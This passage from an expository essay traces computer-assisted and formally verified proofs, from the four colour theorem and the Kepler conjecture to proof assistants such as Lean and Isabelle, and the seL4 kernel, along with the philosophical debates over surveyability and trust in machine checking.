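- A country with seven starts at −1 and needs gifts from at least six of its neighbours to become positive. Two of those six must border each other, and both have five neighbours.
- A country with eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and larger countries fall further short.

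So every such map contains a country with five neighbours that borders another with five or six. These two pairs form an unavoidable list, but neither is reducible, so the list doesn't prove the theorem. The hard part was finding a discharging rule whose list contained only reducible configurations with small enough rings.

### 1,200 hours

Appel and Haken began in 1972 with a program that carried out the discharging. They revised it for years, and by 1975 it often found cleverer approaches than they would have tried. Then they needed changes too deep for the program, so they did the final discharging by hand. From January to June 1976 they alternated between their notes and the computer. When a configuration turned out not to be reducible, they changed the rule to send the charge elsewhere. They made about 500 such changes and analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. John Koch, a graduate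 student, helped write the programs that tested reducibility. The work took 1,200 hours on three computers, and the final list had 1,482 configurations.

The computer scientist Richard Lipton remembers that Haken, a former Siemens engineer, treated the problem as an engineering project. In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), Lipton writes that Haken thought the proof was over-engineered, because he could easily replace any configuration that failed. This makes the proof less fragile than it looks, since one bad configuration would not break it the way one bad step breaks an ordinary chain of deductions.

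The referees split the job as the authors had, checking the discharging from the full notes and the reducibility with their own separate program. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the result. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) quotes Ellen Gethner, a mathematician in Denver, on the worries of the time, such as that a power surge might have made the machine miss the one bad configuration. Appel recalled that the audience split by age after an early talk at Berkeley, where those over forty didn't trust a proof by computer and those under forty didn't trust 700 pages of hand calculation.

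The younger group had a point. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof, mainly for their own peace of mind, and soon gave up. They write in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997) that the computer part "may be a necessary evil", but that the part meant to be checked by hand disturbed them more, because it was extraordinarily complicated and they knew of nobody who had independently checked all of it. They spent a year on their own proof instead. It uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, compared with more than 300 rules in Appel and Haken's proof. Reducibility still needs a computer. A person can check unavoidability in a few months, or a computer can do it in a few minutes.

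Mathematicians accepted this proof immediately, according to Quanta Magazine, although no one could work through its reducibility calculations by hand either. But they could read a much shorter argument, and they could get the programs and rerun them.

### What the formal proof settled

The computer scientist John McCarthy had argued in a 1986 *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* that the proof should make more use of the computer. He wanted a single run of a program, together with a proof that if the program answers yes, the theorem is true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research did much the same with Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. Coq's language can express programs as well as proofs. Gonthier wrote the checks for the 633 configurations as programs in that language, proved them correct, and had Coq run them.

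In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Georges Gonthier writes that formalising the proof in Coq removed its two weakest links. People no longer had to check the combinatorial arguments by hand, or check that specially written programs did what those arguments required. Readers still have to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that produced Coq. But thousands of unrelated jobs also test these tools, whereas only people interested in the four colour theorem would test Appel and Haken's programs.

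A reader also has to check that the formal statement is the right one. Gonthier estimates that this means reading about 30 lines of definitions about maps and 200 about the real numbers. The other 60,000 or so lines need no human review. The share that needs review is much smaller than for the classification of finite simple groups, because maps need few definitions.

The formal proof closely follows the 1997 proof and does not explain why four colours are enough. There was no short explanation in 1976, and there is still none.

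Not every later proof has been checked to Gonthier's standard. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 8,200 configurations, including the 2,822 from Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), which used only the kind that the four steps above can handle. The team writes that no human needs to look at the configurations. The computer also does the discharging analysis, which covers more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods in groups, and the whole check takes a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. There is no formal proof. The team says that one would need a proof system with an accepted formal account of the programming language C++, because the computation is too large for anything slower. They asked Google's Gemini to check the code, but say that this guarantees nothing.

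The team accepted the extra complexity to get a faster way to colour maps. For a map of n countries, the 1997 method takes steps proportional to n², and the new one takes about n log n. For a million countries, that is roughly a trillion steps versus 20 million, ignoring constant factors. Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

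### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

- Proofs in the traditional sense are convincing, formalizable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a mathematician can go through it and check it.
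- Appel and Haken's proof is convincing, and someone could in principle formalize it. It is not surveyable, because nobody could check the reducibility calculations in a lifetime.
- What fills the gap is a computer's report that the calculations succeeded. Our reasons to trust the report are empirical, since they concern how well the machine and its programs work.
- So either the theorem has no proof, or the word "proof" now covers arguments that rest partly on experiment.

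Tymoczko took the second option. He concluded that the four colour theorem was the first mathematical proposition known a posteriori, or from experience, and that mathematics could no longer claim to rely on proofs alone or to be more certain than any natural science.

"Surveyable" has two meanings in this argument, which Otto Bradley Bassler distinguished in 2006. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can follow every step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough. Appel and Haken's proof is not locally surveyable. But it does fairly well on global surveyability, because anyone who has followed the explanation of unavoidable and reducible configurations understands why a complete list of them would prove the theorem. When Tymoczko says that "no mathematician has seen a proof", he can only mean that nobody has seen all the steps.

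The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that a proof need not be locally surveyable, and that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In his view, a proof too complicated for a given reader to follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense, whether a good mathematician wrote it or a computer did using the same methods. Doubts about mistakes concern whether the proof is correct. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, adds that formalizability and surveyability often conflict, which is a serious problem for Tymoczko, who requires both. Even modest proofs become too long to read once formalized, as Bourbaki found.

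Other replies accept that the proof has an empirical element but deny that this was new. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that all calculation has one, whether a person or a machine does it. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on memory, attention and the written figures not changing. On this view, the computer is a better instrument for a job that already needed instruments. Edward Swart pointed out in the same year that any proof by cases has the same structure, whether it has three cases that we can test in our heads or thousands that need a machine. It is hard to say how many cases would turn a proof into an experiment. The computation also differs from an experiment in physics, which tells us something that logic alone does not settle. If a reducibility program gives the wrong answer, we learn that the program or the machine failed, but nothing about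 maps.

Long human proofs support Tymoczko's critics less than they might seem to. The mathematician E. B. Davies, quoted in the blog post *two articles on formal computer proof* (2005), thought that in 1975 every known theorem still had a mathematician who fully understood its proof. If so, Tymoczko correctly noticed that something ended in 1976. But Davies also described the classification of finite simple groups as "distributed" among a large number of mathematicians, so a theorem can lack anyone who fully understands its proof even when no computer is involved.

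Tymoczko's premise that every proof must be surveyable is wrong. Surveying proofs is how mathematicians usually came to know their theorems, but he treated it as part of what a proof is. A weaker version of his conclusion still holds. The logician Dag Prawitz, whose idea about delaying substitutions led to resolution, agreed in 2008 that we know the four colour theorem only a posteriori, because our grounds include the fact that a computer reported success. He didn't think this made the theorem doubtful, and wrote that a computer's report of a proof can be "more trustworthy than a corresponding report from a human".

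After Appel and Haken's 1976 proof, mathematicians who relied on expert readers could no longer trace their belief in the theorem to a person who had checked every step, because part of the evidence was a machine's output. This changed why people believe a theorem, but the record of the four colour theorem suggests that it did not harm reliability. Kempe's proof was short enough for anyone to read, yet the mistake in it lasted 11 years. Gonthier mentions several small errors in Appel and Haken's proof, which were in the part that people had done by hand.

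## The Kepler conjecture and the rise of proof assistants

Georges Gonthier could formalize the four colour theorem in 2005 because people had been building proof assistants for almost forty years. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began one of the first, Automath, in 1967. It was a language for formal proofs, and in the 1970s one of his students used it to formalize a whole textbook on the number systems. Automath treats a proof as an expression, which the computer checks much as it would check that a formula is well formed. Coq and Lean still work this way, but Automath's users had to supply every step themselves.

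Robin Milner began LCF at Stanford in 1972. Its users could type commands that carried out many steps at once, but it stored every step, and long proofs used up the computer's memory. Milner later solved this in Edinburgh with a new programming language, ML. Every value in ML has a type, such as "whole number" or "text". Milner added the type "theorem" and allowed only the kernel's functions to produce values of that type. One such function takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns the theorem a = c. Users could write any program they liked, but it could produce a theorem only by using the kernel for every step, so LCF no longer had to store the steps.

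This design allows very small kernels. John Harrison's HOL Light, a descendant of LCF, has a kernel with ten rules of inference and three axioms, written in about 400 lines of code (Hales 2014, *Developments in Formal Proofs*).

Mike Gordon at Cambridge had turned LCF into the original HOL in the 1980s, mainly to verify computer hardware, and Lawrence Paulson, also at Cambridge, began Isabelle in 1986. In 1989 French researchers released Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), which combines de Bruijn's idea of writing proofs as expressions with Milner's commands. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013 while at Microsoft, combines the same two ideas. Andrzej Trybulec began Mizar, which came from neither Automath nor LCF, in Poland in 1973. He designed its language to look like ordinary mathematical prose.

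### Proving a theorem with tactics

Milner's commands are now known as tactics. The user starts with a goal, and each tactic changes it or splits it into simpler ones until none are left. Here is a proof in Lean that the square of an even number is even:

```
theorem even_square (n : ℕ) (h : ∃ k, n = 2 * k) :
    ∃ m, n * n = 2 * m := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use k * n
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if n is twice some number k, then n × n is twice some number m. The other four lines are tactics, and Lean displays the current goal after each one.

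| Tactic | What it does | Goal afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | some m satisfies n × n = 2 × m |
| `obtain` | gives the name k to the number with n = 2 × k | the same |
| `use k * n` | proposes k × n as the value of m | n × n = 2 × (k × n) |
| `rw [hk]` | replaces n with 2 × k | (2 × k) × (2 × k) = 2 × (k × (2 × k)) |
| `ring` | proves equations that follow from the usual laws of algebra | none |

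The only idea in this proof is the value of m, which the user has to supply. If the user wrote `use k` instead, the goal would become n × n = 2 × k, which is false unless k is 0, so no later tactic could finish the proof. The last tactic, `ring`, automatically chooses which laws of algebra to apply and in what order.

### Sledgehammer

Users of proof assistants spend much of their time looking for theorems that they can cite. Hales kept a record of about ten thousand of his own searches during one project. By the early 2000s, resolution provers such as Vampire were far more powerful than Isabelle's own automation, according to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), and Paulson and his colleagues built Sledgehammer so that Isabelle's users could call on them with one click. It works in four steps:

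1. It picks a few hundred theorems from the library that look relevant to the goal, since the thousands available would overwhelm the provers.
2. It translates the goal and these theorems from Isabelle's richer logic into first-order logic.
3. It runs several provers on the translation at the same time, typically for 30 seconds.
4. If one of them finds a proof, a small prover inside Isabelle proves the goal again from the same theorems. It usually succeeds, because it has only a handful to combine.

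Hales gives an example from a similar tool for HOL Light. The goal was to show that a triangle in space, including its interior, has no volume. The tool found three facts in the library: the triangle is part of the flat set its corners span, such a flat set has no volume, and any part of a set without volume has no volume. It then combined them without help.

In 2010 Sascha Böhme and Tobias Nipkow tested Sledgehammer on 1,240 goals from seven Isabelle projects. With three provers running for 30 seconds, it proved 46% of them, according to *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* by Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues. With two minutes per prover, the rate rose only to 48%, as reported in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013). By 2015 a newer version with six provers and better hardware proved 75% of the same goals in 30 seconds.

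But Sledgehammer's developers had spent those five years tuning it on these goals. Blanchette and colleagues therefore tested it on 6,934 goals from 128 randomly chosen parts of the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle proofs. The provers found proofs for about 61%, a few of which Isabelle couldn't rebuild. This test used a slightly older version, which explains some of the gap. Success rates for individual parts ranged from 10% to 100%.

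Even 61% overstates how much work the tool saves, because the goals came from finished proofs, where a person had already found the steps leading to the theorem. *QED at Large* (2020) notes that in a project still under way, goals change as people explore, and a hammer doesn't necessarily lead to progress. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) reports that Sledgehammer alone solved 10.4% of whole problems from mathematics competitions, in two minutes each. If a proof had twenty steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the tool would complete all of them about once in 27,000 attempts.

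So a person still had to break the proof into steps small enough for Sledgehammer. *Thor* (2022) gives a proof that √2 is irrational in which a person writes the intermediate claims and Sledgehammer justifies each one. Paulson (2022), in *Sledgehammer*, advises users to keep their goals simple and to run Isabelle's ordinary simplification first. One user, quoted in slides from the research project Lean Forward, thought the tool had made them three to five times as productive. Language models have since taken over some of the work of breaking proofs into steps. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), a model searches for a proof, and if the search fails, Sledgehammer tries the most promising unfinished goals, which are often simpler than the original.

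### Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. This arrangement fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hilbert included the question in his 1900 list of problems, and in 1953 László Fejes Tóth proposed a detailed strategy for answering it. He was also the first to suggest using a computer. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley claimed a proof, and Thomas Hales published counterexamples to it. In August 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof.

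The proof first reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its neighbours, by dividing space into cells that fit the packing. In the version that was later formalized, the balls have radius 1, so their centres are at least 2 apart. Each neighbour of a chosen ball gets a score that falls steadily from 1 at distance 2 to 0 at distance 2.52. The claim is that these scores never add up to more than 12. In the cannonball pyramid, each ball touches 12 others and the next nearest are about 2.83 away, so the total is exactly 12.

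To prove this, suppose that some cluster of neighbours scores more than 12. Its pattern can be drawn as a planar graph, a network of points and lines that don't cross, and the graph of any such cluster must satisfy a long list of conditions. One program lists all the graphs that do. Another shows that no balls could be arranged in any of those patterns. A third proves nearly a thousand inequalities about lengths and angles on which the rest of the argument depends. The text of the proof takes up another 300 pages.

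The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to review the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In the 1970s, the referees of the four colour theorem had been able to check the computer's part with a program of their own. The Kepler referees checked many claims and found them essentially correct, but they couldn't reliably check every step. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review went on for years, until the referees "became exhausted and quit". The full proof came out in 2006 without their complete certification.

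Hales was frustrated and decided to bypass the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the conjecture. The name comes from the letters FPK, for Formal Proof of Kepler. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work and finished the 500,000-line proof on 10 August 2014.

### What the formal theorem says

Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give the formal statement. For every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most

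πr³/√18 + cr²

centres of balls. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives the density, which is at most π/√18 + c/r. As the container grows, c/r shrinks to zero and leaves Kepler's bound. The condition on r is necessary because a tiny container around the centre of one ball still holds one centre, while the bound would be close to zero.

The team counted balls instead of measuring volumes so that readers wouldn't need to check a formal theory of volume. The resulting statement is short enough to read in a few minutes. They also proved a theorem showing that the definitions behind the statement, such as those of π, square roots and distance, behave as expected. This is good protection against the kind of error in the Fermat example, where a statement looked right but was false.

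### What was hard

Hales had assumed that he would formalize the existing text, but it grew as he made it precise. At one point it was nearly 600 pages long, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer, and Hales rewrote the proof around it. Each week he asked himself whether revising the mathematics or formalizing it would help the project more, and until shortly before the end he always concluded that revising would. The formal proof therefore follows a new book by Hales, and the team doesn't claim that it verified the 1998 proof.

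The calculations raised a different problem, because a proof assistant can't just accept a program's output. For the graphs, the team needed to show that certain sets of conditions contradict each other. Their paper gives a small example, with the conditions x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If x² is replaced with a new variable y, and all that is kept about y is that it is at least 4, then x + y is at least 6, but the first condition says that it is at most 3. The conditions are now linear, meaning that they contain no powers or products of variables. Standard programs can find numbers to multiply such conditions by so that they add up to an absurdity, such as 0 ≤ −3. HOL Light only has to do the multiplying and adding, so the proof doesn't depend on the program that found the numbers being correct. This replacement was too crude for about half the graphs, so a program split those into cases. Verifying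 all 43,078 linear systems took about 15 hours.

The inequalities about lengths and angles were the hardest part. Suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2. We can't try every value of x, but a computer can calculate with whole ranges. The arctangent lies between about 0.79 and 1.11, so the difference lies between 1 − 1.11 = −0.11 and 2 − 0.79 = 1.21. This range includes negative numbers because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as if they could differ. A better method starts from the value at the midpoint, which is about 0.517 at x = 1.5, and calculates how far the function can move from it. The slope there is about 0.69 and changes slowly, so the function moves by at most 0.409 over a distance of 0.5. It therefore stays above 0.108 for every x between 1 and 2.

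Most of Flyspeck's inequalities have several variables, up to six, and the method worked only after the team cut their domains into smaller boxes, which produced more than 23,000 inequalities. The ordinary program finished in about 10 hours after Hales reworked it, but HOL Light took about 5,000 processor-hours in the cloud because it carries out even the addition of two numbers as a logical deduction. It would have taken far longer without Alexey Solovyev, whose many improvements included building large addition and multiplication tables inside HOL Light so that it could look up results it had already proved.

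### Errors and the weakest link

The most serious error was in the most technical part of the original text and remained in the published version. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) corrects it. The project also corrected hundreds of small errors, including one in the program that lists the graphs. The 1998 calculation happened not to run the faulty lines, so its list was right, but the same bug made an early draft of the new proof miss two graphs. Each was a possible counterexample that nobody would have examined if the bug had remained.

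Other formalization projects have also uncovered errors. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) mentions that when Sébastien Gouëzel tried to formalize a geometry theorem by Vladimir Shchur, he found an error that was not trivial to repair, though the theorem survived, as it did in Flyspeck.

The formal proof also has a weak point. Gertrud Bauer and Nipkow verified the list of graphs in Isabelle, which can turn a formula into an ordinary program, run it and accept the answer. The list has 18,762 graphs, and the program goes through about two billion others to produce it. HOL Light's kernel doesn't accept results obtained this way, so people copied the statement of the result from Isabelle into HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light proof takes it as an assumption. Hales still calls this the weakest link in the project. The risk is small because copying a statement requires no mathematical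 reasoning, but a copying error could damage the proof and no kernel would detect it.

Others have rechecked most of the formal proof. Mark Adams replayed its main part in another proof assistant, HOL Zero, and a group at Radboud University reran the inequalities. Adams recommends that auditors of formal proofs assume malicious intent instead of arguing that an innocent mistake is unlikely. Hales and colleagues write that only a small part of such an audit requires specialized mathematical expertise, because any trained user of the software can do the rest. In the 1998 review, by contrast, experts had to follow the argument itself. So the grounds for believing the Kepler conjecture had already changed by 2014, while people were still writing almost all of the formal proof.

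### The odd-order theorem

Between 2006 and 2012 Gonthier led a project to formalize the theorem that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the turns of a Rubik's Cube, and a solvable one breaks down into simple pieces whose sizes are prime numbers. Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved the theorem in 1963 in 255 pages, without any large calculation. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, reports more than 150,000 lines of Coq, with about 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. Knies recounts in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* that Gonthier emailed his colleagues "This is really the End" when the work was finished on 20 September 2012. The team had to correct or rephrase only a few arguments because other mathematicians had spent decades simplifying the proof,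 whereas Flyspeck started from a new one. Almost 80% of the lines are general algebra that later projects can use. Flyspeck left tools for checking inequalities, and Harrison extended HOL Light's libraries for it, but its members stated most of their own lemmas only as generally as the Kepler conjecture required.

### How much longer a formal proof is

The odd-order project also shows how much longer a formal proof is than an ordinary one. The books it followed have about 250 pages, and their formal version has about 40,000 lines. That is 160 lines a page, or four to five formal lines for each line of text. De Bruijn had noticed with Automath that this ratio stays fairly constant throughout a text, and formalizers named it the de Bruijn factor.

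A factor of four or five is much smaller than Bourbaki's several hundred signs for the tiniest proof suggests. Bourbaki imagined writing everything out in basic symbols, but a formal proof can cite a library theorem by name, and a single tactic can stand for hundreds of small steps, as `ring` does in a harder problem than the one above. Someone still has to write the library, and if we include the background algebra, the odd-order theorem took about 600 lines a page. Flyspeck took nearly 1,700 lines a page (500,000 lines for 300 pages), though this comparison is rough because some of those lines deal with the computer calculations.

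Flyspeck's 20 work-years amount to about 100 lines per person per working day, which takes far less than a day to type, so length alone doesn't explain why the work was so slow. Gonthier's team spent the most time on its libraries, choosing definitions that suited later proofs and rewriting those that didn't. Hales spent his time revising the mathematics and searching for lemmas. Automation shortened the small steps, but people still had to do everything else.

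### Mathlib and the pace of human work

The obvious remedy was a shared library, so that people wouldn't have to rewrite the same background. People submitted articles to Isabelle's archive separately, like papers to a journal, and by 2015 it had grown to about a million lines in 11 years. But Blanchette and colleagues found that contributors seldom built on each other's work. Only nine other articles directly used the most popular one, and about half of the 215 articles had no connection to any other.

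Lean's users instead put everything into one mathematical library, Mathlib. Mario Carneiro, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and Johannes Hölzl started it in 2017 by moving parts of Lean's own code into a separate library. Lean had few users at first, but by October 2026, Hales writes, more than 700 people had contributed to Mathlib, and it had over 100,000 definitions.

A large library makes the next proof easier, but until 2025 people still had to write that proof. For example, the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a given number, had already been formalized in Isabelle and HOL Light, but Lean's users couldn't simply copy those proofs into a different logic. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich drew up a plan that broke the proof into small goals, and software engineers volunteered a few hours at weekends to prove them. According to the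 Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the goals that remained in June 2025 took a workshop five eight-hour days. That September, the company Math Inc. used an AI to formalize the theorem, with people stepping in whenever it got stuck.

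## Software verification and the seL4 kernel

Proof assistants also check proofs about computer programs. While Hales's team was formalizing the Kepler conjecture, a group in Sydney used Isabelle to prove that the seL4 operating-system kernel meets its specification, a formal statement of what a program is supposed to do. Engineers want such a proof to show that the program works, and few hope to learn anything from the proof itself. Software is therefore a good place to see how much harm an unreadable proof does.

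### Proving a three-line program

This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
i := 0; s := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1; s := s + i
```

To prove the program correct, we first have to state what "correct" means. A simple specification does this with a precondition, which must hold before the program starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it stops. Here the precondition is that n is a whole number and at least 0, and the postcondition is that s = n(n + 1)/2.

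A tester could run the program for a few hundred values of n, but a proof has to cover all of them, and the loop runs a different number of times for each. The solution is to find an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Ours is that s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. We then prove three claims:

- The invariant holds at the start. Both i and s are 0, so the formula becomes 0 = 0, and the precondition gives 0 ≤ n.
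- Each pass through the loop preserves it. A pass happens only if i < n, so i + 1 ≤ n. The new value of s is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i.
- When the loop stops, the invariant gives the postcondition. At that point i is not less than n, and the invariant limits it to at most n, so i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2.

The program also has to stop, and it does, because n − i falls by one on each pass through the loop and can't go below zero. Once someone supplies the invariant, software can write out these claims, and a prover can often settle them.

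The proof is useful only if the precondition and postcondition are right. If the precondition allowed n to be −2, the loop would never run and s would stay at 0, while the formula gives 1. The proof also assumes that s can be a number of any size. On a computer that stores s in 32 bits, the sum for n = 100,000 doesn't fit, and the program returns 705,082,704 instead of 5,000,050,000. Adding to the precondition that n is at most 92,681 fixes this. The postcondition is also too weak, because a program that sets both n and s to 0 satisfies it. The specification should also require that n keeps its original value.

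### What the seL4 team proved

An operating system's kernel is the part with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can compromise every other program. A proof assistant's kernel is something different. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It is that small partly because the software that controls devices runs outside it, as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

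Their proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel. The way each one chooses which task to run next shows how they differ.

| Description | Length in Isabelle | How it chooses the next task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | Take any task that is ready, or the idle task |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | Search the queues from the highest priority down and take the first ready task |
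| C program | 15,000 lines | Do the same search with pointers and arrays |

The abstract specification defines what the kernel does, and the executable specification defines how it does it. The team first wrote the executable specification as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, which a tool then translated into Isabelle.

The team proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that the lower one never does anything the upper one forbids. They first defined when a state of the C program corresponds to a state of the specification. For example, a chain of pointers in memory might correspond to a list of waiting tasks. They then proved that if two states correspond and the C program carries out an operation, the specification allows an operation after which the states still correspond. So every run of the C program, however long, matches a run that the specification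 permits. The correspondence plays the same role as the invariant in the three-line program.

The C code therefore never crashes, never uses an invalid pointer and always finishes handling a request. The proof makes no assumptions about the programs running on the kernel, so it holds even if they are malicious.

The kernel also needed more than 150 invariants of its own. One is that if an object in memory refers to another, the kernel can trace the second back to the first. The kernel relies on this to remove every remaining reference to an object before deleting it. But every operation has to preserve the invariant, including those that never delete anything. Establishing the invariants took about 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof, which linked the two specifications.

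Before the team began to verify the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects. Verification found another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware used the value 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code checked for 0.

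The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. The proof has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that it would fill 3,500 printed pages.

In 2009 the theorem assumed that the compiler that turns C into machine code, the assembly code, the 1,200 lines that start the kernel up, and the hardware, including its memory caching, all worked correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the kernel's machine code correctly implements the C program, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

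### The argument that nobody would read the proofs

Thirty years before the seL4 proof, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. They started from mathematics, where in their view confidence in a theorem grows as colleagues hear about its proof, referees read it, and other people restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. They held that the proof does not produce this confidence by itself and that formal logic plays almost no part.

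A proof about a program gets none of this attention. It can run to dozens of pages for even a tiny program, and it contains no ideas anyone would want to tell a friend about. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote, so people must believe it blindly or not at all.

They also had practical objections. Specifications of real software are long and peculiar. Their example was the payroll of the French railways, which needed more than 3,000 rates of pay. Real programs also change all the time, and they saw no reason why a proof about one version should help with the next. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought the programmer would still not know how safe the program was, and they expected that in practice the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

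The seL4 proof refuted that prediction, though the guess about length was not far off. The evidence on how much work changes require is mixed. The seL4 team once added a request that combined several existing ones, which took a day to program and less than a week to verify. Another change, which gave programs single-use permissions to answer messages, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify because it broke invariants throughout the kernel.

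Within months, the claim about belief drew replies, which the magazine printed as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that "a general election" can't decide which. W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler.

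Maurer also argued that program proofs can contain ideas worth telling. A colleague of his couldn't show that a certain short sorting program always stops. The program moves back and forth through 100 numbers, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, so its position I doesn't steadily increase. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he realized that he should count all the pairs in the wrong order, including those that aren't neighbours, and he drove back to tell his colleague. If U is the number of such pairs, then 2U − I + 99 falls in every pass. Without a swap, I goes up by one. With a swap, U goes down by one and I goes down by at most one, so the total still falls. The total never goes below zero, so the program must stop.

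A program proof can have an idea simple enough to explain in conversation, along with many details that nobody wants to hear but a proof assistant can check. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, distinguish two roles of a proof, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why. They expected computers to take over the certifying and leave the explaining to people. For software, certifying is most of what anyone needs. De Millo and his colleagues were right that nobody would read the long proofs, but wrong that this leaves only blind faith, because a reader can have good reasons to trust the checker.

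An unreadable software proof still causes trouble for whoever has to repair it after the program changes, whereas in mathematics the loss is mainly to readers who wanted to understand the theorem.

In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport wrote that the 1979 paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He objected most to its picture of verification, which he thought only the most naive advocates held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them. The paper still divides readers. Lipton (2019) recounts in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when the computer scientist Harry Lewis chose it for a book of classic papers, one of his colleagues complained of "polemical overreach".

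Their point about specifications has held up better. In one 1979 letter, Joshua Turner of an insurance company argued that a formal specification is a kind of program, about as long as the real one and just as likely to contain errors, so a verifier would show only that the two agree. Maurer accepted that nobody can prove what users want. He distinguished between whether a program meets its specification and whether the specification is right, and thought most bugs in practice were errors in the specification.

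Turner's comparison is too pessimistic for seL4. The abstract specification is a third as long as the C program when both are written in the same notation, and it uses simpler concepts. Comparing the versions also exposed those 144 defects. But Klein and his colleagues concede that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. A reader can check the statement of the Kepler conjecture in a few minutes, whereas seL4's theorem depends on 4,900 lines of specification.

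### Fetzer's objection about the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and we know how physical things behave only from experience. A chip may be faulty or overheat, and no proof can rule that out. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

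Ten verification researchers responded with *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), which called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a goal that nobody had. Fetzer replied that C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had described that goal when he called programming "an exact science", in which deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal everything that will happen when it runs. Fetzer added that he did not think verification useless, only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

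The logician Jon Barwise gave a better answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), arguing that all applied mathematics has this gap. A theorem about a program concerns a mathematical model of the computer, and it is a mistake to confuse the two, because the theorem applies to the real machine only as far as the model fits. Barwise saw no reason to think that computers are worse in this respect than anything else we model. If anything they are better, because people designed them and know how they work.

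Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics with random noise added to hide whether a particular person is in the data. The mathematics assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, and a researcher named Mironov used the rounding to break the protection. A talk by Lean's developers describes SampCert, a project that generates the noise in whole numbers and includes more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. Amazon's cloud service now uses it.

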